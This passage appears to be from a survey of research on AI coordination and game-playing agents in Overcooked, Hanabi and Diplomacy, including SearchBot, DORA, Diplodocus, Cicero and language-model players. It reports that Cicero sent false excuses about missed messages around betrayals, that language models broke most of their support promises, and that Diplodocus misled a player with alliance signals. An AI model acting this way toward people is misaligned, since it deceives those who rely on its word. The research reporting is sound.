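*ZSC-Eval* (2023) found larger differences between training methods in kitchens where the chefs had to interact more often. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens, including some where only one chef can see which soup is on order. That chef can press a button that shows the recipe to both players, but pressing it loses points. Agents trained by self-play avoid the penalty by inventing a private signal, such as putting a particular ingredient on a counter, which an unfamiliar partner misreads.

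Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave the same kitchens to language models that can write, run and revise programs. Each model had up to two hours to write a program that would work well with partners written independently, but it could test the program only with copies of itself. The table compares their results for GPT-6 Astra with the scores that Gessler and colleagues reported. "Strangers" are agents or programs from separate runs of the same method, and wrong deliveries cost points:

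| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: strangers | Fictitious Co-Play: strangers | GPT-6 Astra's programs: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 1 | 191 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 13 | 211 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 150 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 155 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 |

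Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population for Fictitious Co-Play, which may have lowered its scores. The programs also worked well with programs written by other companies' models. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, so it had probably not memorised solutions to them. But language models learn from much of the same text, which may lead them to the same obvious conventions. Chirra and colleagues also did not test the programs with people.

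When the researchers asked for the highest score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints, agents that coordinate well with each other can coordinate poorly with people. Agents trained with a method for zero-shot coordination averaged 23.8 out of 25 with partners from other training runs, but 5.2 with a program that follows conventions human players use. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with that program, and 20.3 when the model received a written description of the conventions.

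Chirra and colleagues also trained a neural network by self-play, penalizing it for departing from the moves of one of these convention-following programs. With GPT-6 Astra's program as the guide, the network averaged 24.1 with separately trained partners and 22.0 with the program that follows human conventions. That program averages only 21.1 with a copy of itself. Researchers have similarly kept agents for the board game Diplomacy close to human play during training.

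## Diplomacy: equilibria that do not fit human players

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe, and a player rarely gets far without help from the others. The game therefore combines the problems of poker and Overcooked. An agent trained entirely by self-play beat top players at the two-player version, but did no better than the average person in the seven-player game. The agents that did best among people also searched for equilibria, but with a penalty for departing from how people play.

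### Why support needs shared expectations

The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and as many armies and fleets, and the first to control 18 centres wins. If nobody does, the players share the points. Under the most common rule in this research, player *i*, who holds *C*ᵢ centres, scores

*C*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *C*ⱼ².

If four players survive with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, they score 44, 31, 20 and 5 per cent. The seven scores add to 100 per cent, so the average score is 1/7, or 14.3 per cent.

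All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit. Every unit has the same strength, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a defender. An attacker with one supporter can dislodge a defender that has none. A player may support another player's unit, but the support counts only if it exactly matches what that unit does.

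Suppose two neighbours, A and B, each have one unit next to an enemy province, and both want the enemy out:

| | B supports A's attack | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | The attack succeeds | Both attacks fail |
| **A supports B's attack** | Nothing happens | The attack succeeds |

Two Diplomacy players attacking together face the same coordination problem as two Overcooked players in a corridor. They have to agree on which of them attacks and which supports, so there are two workable plans if they have one province to target and four if they have two. If each player picks one of the four at random, they will agree a quarter of the time. In the "no-press" version, which most of this research uses, players can't talk, so they have to rely on their moves and on what experienced players usually do.

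Two players can also gain together at the expense of a third, so the minimax theorem doesn't protect anyone here.

### SearchBot: equilibrium search on top of human play

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a network to imitate the above-average players in 46,148 online games. Their agent, SearchBot, uses this network to list likely sets of orders for every player on the current turn. It then uses regret matching to compute an approximate equilibrium over these sets of orders, assuming that everyone will play like the network afterwards.

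SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website and scored 26.6 per cent, nearly twice the average. It ranked 17th of 901 players.

Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which assumes that the other six players follow the imitation network on the current turn as well and plays the best response. The table shows the average score of one agent in a game with six copies of another, in per cent:

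| One copy of | Six imitation networks | Six BRBots | Six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation network** | – | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **BRBot** | 69.3 | – | 11.1 |
| **SearchBot** | 52.7 | 17.2 | – |

BRBot did better than SearchBot against the opponents it was built to beat, but worse when the two played each other. Best responses to poker programs had the same weakness.

Gray and colleagues pointed out that people might copy a successful agent's style and others might then learn to exploit it. To test for such exploitation, they invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play repeatedly against six copies of the same agent. Over 35 games against each agent, the experts' average score was 39.1 per cent against an older imitation agent, 22.5 per cent against the new imitation network and 5.7 per cent against SearchBot. They played SearchBot last, when they had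 the most practice.

An exploiter trained by reinforcement learning did better, scoring at least 42 per cent. But SearchBot takes a minute or more per turn, which is too slow for training, so the exploiter faced a faster network that imitates SearchBot and plays worse.

### DORA: training without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained their agent, DORA, without human games, only by having it play itself. On each turn, one network proposes sets of orders for every player and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium from these estimates, plays its part of that equilibrium and trains both networks on the result.

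A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so a network that never proposes a good set may never learn it. In one position, France stands well unless Austria finds one of two particular sets of orders, and a random choice would hit one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore looks for better replies to add to its list of candidates, as double oracle does. It finds them by changing the orders of neighbouring units in sets that already look good.

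The researchers first tested DORA in a popular zero-sum version for two players, France against Austria. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent in 13 games as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its average score across both sides was 78 per cent.

Like KataGo, DORA was still easy to exploit. Bakhtin and colleagues kept DORA fixed and trained a copy of its networks further to beat it. This exploiter won 90.5 per cent of games, or 85.8 per cent when DORA also searched for extra replies during play. They note that an exploiter has the easier task because it doesn't have to balance its own probabilities against an opponent who might respond.

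In the seven-player game, the results depended on who filled the other six seats. The third agent in this table started from networks that imitate people and then trained by the same kind of equilibrium search, though its proposals during training still came from the imitation network:

| One copy of | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six agents that started from human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SearchBot** | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
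| **DORA** | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| **Agent that started from human play** | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

A difference in strength can't explain why SearchBot and DORA each scored below the average of 14.3 per cent when one copy played six of the other. The stronger agent should have scored above average against six copies of the weaker one. The same pattern appeared when DORA was trained a second time with different random numbers and the two versions played each other. One copy from the first run scored 7.5 per cent among six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2 per cent among six from the first.

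### What the low scores prove

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplomacy probably has many incompatible equilibria, and that each training run settles near one of them. When six agents share a convention and the seventh follows a different one, the six support each other's units correctly, while the seventh offers support that nobody uses and expects support that never comes. On this reading, an agent can play its own equilibrium well and still fail among people, because people follow a different one.

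The scores fit this explanation but do not show that any of these groups had reached an equilibrium. The researchers could not check this in a game so large. The training method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. With two players it is guaranteed to reach one under ideal conditions, but the exploiter still won nine games in ten in the two-player version.

The agents may instead have come to rely on each other's habits, as in laser tag, or met positions they had never practised, as in Overcooked. The evidence from independent training also comes from only two runs. Whichever explanation is right, self-play alone did not produce an agent that could work with strangers.

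### A penalty for leaving human play

Starting from human play is not enough by itself, because an agent can drift away from it during training. A method called piKL, which Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the search close to human play throughout. Let τᵢ be a strategy that imitates what people do in player *i*'s position. The search then replaces the player's payoff with

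*u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where πᵢ is the player's strategy, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies and λᵢ sets the size of the penalty. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)),

with the sum over all actions *a*. It is zero when the two strategies are identical and grows when π often chooses actions that people rarely choose.

If the other players' strategies are fixed and action *a* has an expected score of *Q*(*a*), the best strategy under this penalty chooses each action with probability proportional to

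τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Suppose that people in some position choose among three plans:

| Plan | Share of people | Expected score | Chosen when λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.20 | 58.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| B | 29% | 0.25 | 40.0% | 90.1% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 0.26 | 1.5% | 8.4% | 99.9% |

With a high λ, the agent plays much like a person. With a moderate λ, it nearly always chooses plan B, which people know well and which is clearly better than A. It chooses plan C to gain one more point only when λ is very low. This is risky if C depends on a partner who isn't expecting it, because a small error in the estimate would wipe out the gain.

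In a real position, each player's expected scores depend on what the others do, so the search adjusts all seven strategies to each other over many rounds, with a separate penalty for each strategy. The penalty can also determine which convention the search finds. In the corridor where 70 per cent of people step right, a search that starts undecided will lean right, and both players' strategies will then reinforce that choice.

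### Different penalties for oneself and for others

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, observed that an agent needn't assume the same λ for itself as for the other players. Varying the two separately covers several strategies that otherwise look unrelated:

| λ for the other players | λ for the agent | Result |
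|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitation of human play |
| Very high | Zero | Best response to imitated human play |
| Zero | Zero | Ordinary equilibrium search |
| A mixture of high and low | Low | Diplodocus |

The first three are extremes, and the last is a compromise, much like a restricted Nash response with *p* between 0 and 1.

Diplodocus uses an extension called DiL-piKL, which draws λ at random from a list in every round of the search. In effect, the agent faces a population of players, some who stick closely to human habits and others who mostly maximise their score. On most turns the list is 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the agent chooses its own orders with the lowest value. On the first turn, all the values are higher, so that the agent's openings vary as people's do.

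Bakhtin and colleagues put this search inside DORA's training loop and produced two agents. Diplodocus-Low trained with penalty weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. As training went on, agents without the penalty became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High improved its play and kept most of its accuracy.

### The tournament with people

The researchers then entered four agents in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven was an agent but not which one. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid them an hourly wage instead of offering prizes. The agents were the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and a new BRBot. This BRBot was trained like Diplodocus, but with no penalty for itself and a nearly infinite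 one for everyone else, which made it an approximate best response to imitated human play over the whole game.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank by Elo among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, and the ranking covers the 39 people and four agents who played at least five. The Elo ratings adjust for the opponents' strength and for the country each player played, since some starting positions are better than others. A person who averaged 25 per cent over 13 games came second.

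Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or to separate it clearly from BRBot. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot has a standard error of nearly 6 points. DORA's 14-point deficit is much harder to attribute to chance, and DORA scored about what an average player would.

A second test did separate the agents. In games among AI agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13, with standard errors of 1 point. The choice of opponents favoured Diplodocus, because five of the eight standard opponents also used DiL-piKL, but the agents finished in the same order as in the tournament.

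### Why the pure best response did worse

One reason Bakhtin and colleagues give for BRBot's lower scores is that a network trained to imitate people plays worse than they do and makes blunders they would avoid. A best response to that network learns to count on those blunders. Diplodocus assumes that the other players are human-like but unlikely to choose a very bad move, so it relies less on mistakes that real people wouldn't make.

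The agents also judge positions differently. In some positions, a player can hold off a stronger enemy indefinitely, but only by playing accurately. An agent that expects everyone to blunder later in the game will misjudge these positions, whereas Diplodocus learned their value from games in which the players blundered less.

Three expert players reviewed 28 games each without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They had more complaints about BRBot's cooperation than about its tactics. One expert found that it signalled friendship to every neighbour at once, which made the signals uninformative. Another saw it support moves that suggested a neighbour was welcome to its own centres. The reviewers also found that DORA picked needless fights and failed to allow for players who hold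 grudges.

The experts also disagreed about Diplodocus-Low. One called it exceptional and another called it very weak, saying it abandoned its own territory for "questionable adventures". Each expert had seen only seven of its games, one as each country.

Such gambles can be good responses to the particular people playing. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a later Diplomacy agent, describes several of them in an account collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When playing Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built fleets early and left its border with France weakly defended. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a Germany that built fleets. The opening works as long as French players think that way.

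In another game Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered Zijlstra's home territory and then repeatedly gave his units support they did not need. He took this as an offer of alliance, lowered his guard and suffered a crippling attack. Such a signal can mislead only someone who shares the convention, which Diplodocus had learned from human games.

Zijlstra has adopted some of these ideas, such as retreating to easily defended areas instead of protecting his home centres. He suspects that the full German opening would raise his average, but he still avoids it because he doesn't like to risk games that he would otherwise do well in.

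### Cicero: adding conversation

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. A self-play agent that could send messages freely would almost certainly not learn English on its own, so it would need human data to negotiate with people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model trained on human games with a planning algorithm related to piKL.

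Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so it generally did not lie. Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, explains that a filter rejected messages that would hurt its position. When Cicero was about to betray someone, the filter rejected all the honest messages, so it sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, probably because people in the training games said this after a silence. The excuse worked well the first time, but not when repeated on the same player.

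Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that Wongkamjan and colleagues later analysed Cicero's play and attributed its success mainly to strategy rather than communication.

### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models have since improved quickly from a low start. In the tests for *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish even a minimal single-player version of the game. Later that year, Duffy and colleagues showed that much of the difficulty came from the description of the board. With a better text description, models with 24 billion parameters could play complete games with negotiation.

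Duffy and colleagues compared models by having each play France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points and Kimi-K2 second with 40.6, on a scale that combines survival, centres and early victory. Without negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours had made it reluctant to attack them. But these scores are all against one fixed and fairly weak opponent, and they found that Kimi-K2, aggressive in these games, became much more restrained against stronger models.

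The models were also unreliable allies. Two AI judges compared four models' promises with their next orders and found that each model broke between 66 and 76 per cent of its promises to support another player's unit. Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because models often write invalid support orders.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model for the version of Diplomacy without talk. They generated games with an agent that imitates people, used piKL to estimate the value of its moves and trained the model on the results, using about 1.5 per cent as much data as Cicero needed. The model chooses orders for one unit at a time, which avoids the enormous list of combinations. In games without search among a population of five agents, it averaged a score of 23.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 for Cicero and 5.7 for DORA. DipLLM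 also scored above an even share against six copies of Cicero that were allowed to search, but Xu and colleagues did not test it with people.

Newer general models can still do badly without special training. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.4 played Austria, which starts with three centres. It typically finished with four and came close to elimination in 27 per cent of games. An agent with a bank of learned skills, such as scouting its borders before attacking, never fell below three centres.

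Drift is again a problem in reinforcement learning on the full game, in language as well as moves. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies two training runs of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, only one of which improved the model's play. The reward was mostly for gaining centres, with a small bonus for sending messages, and the training had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Among other changes during the successful run, the model changed how often it asked other players questions and how often it wrote as Napoleon, complete with royal titles.

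Training on human conversation, by contrast, can make language models negotiate more like people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by tactic, such as discussing moves, building rapport or apologising. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and fine-tuning on messages from human games brought them closer. In the human games, players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more centres. This correlation may not be causal, because players who are doing well may also have more allies to talk to.
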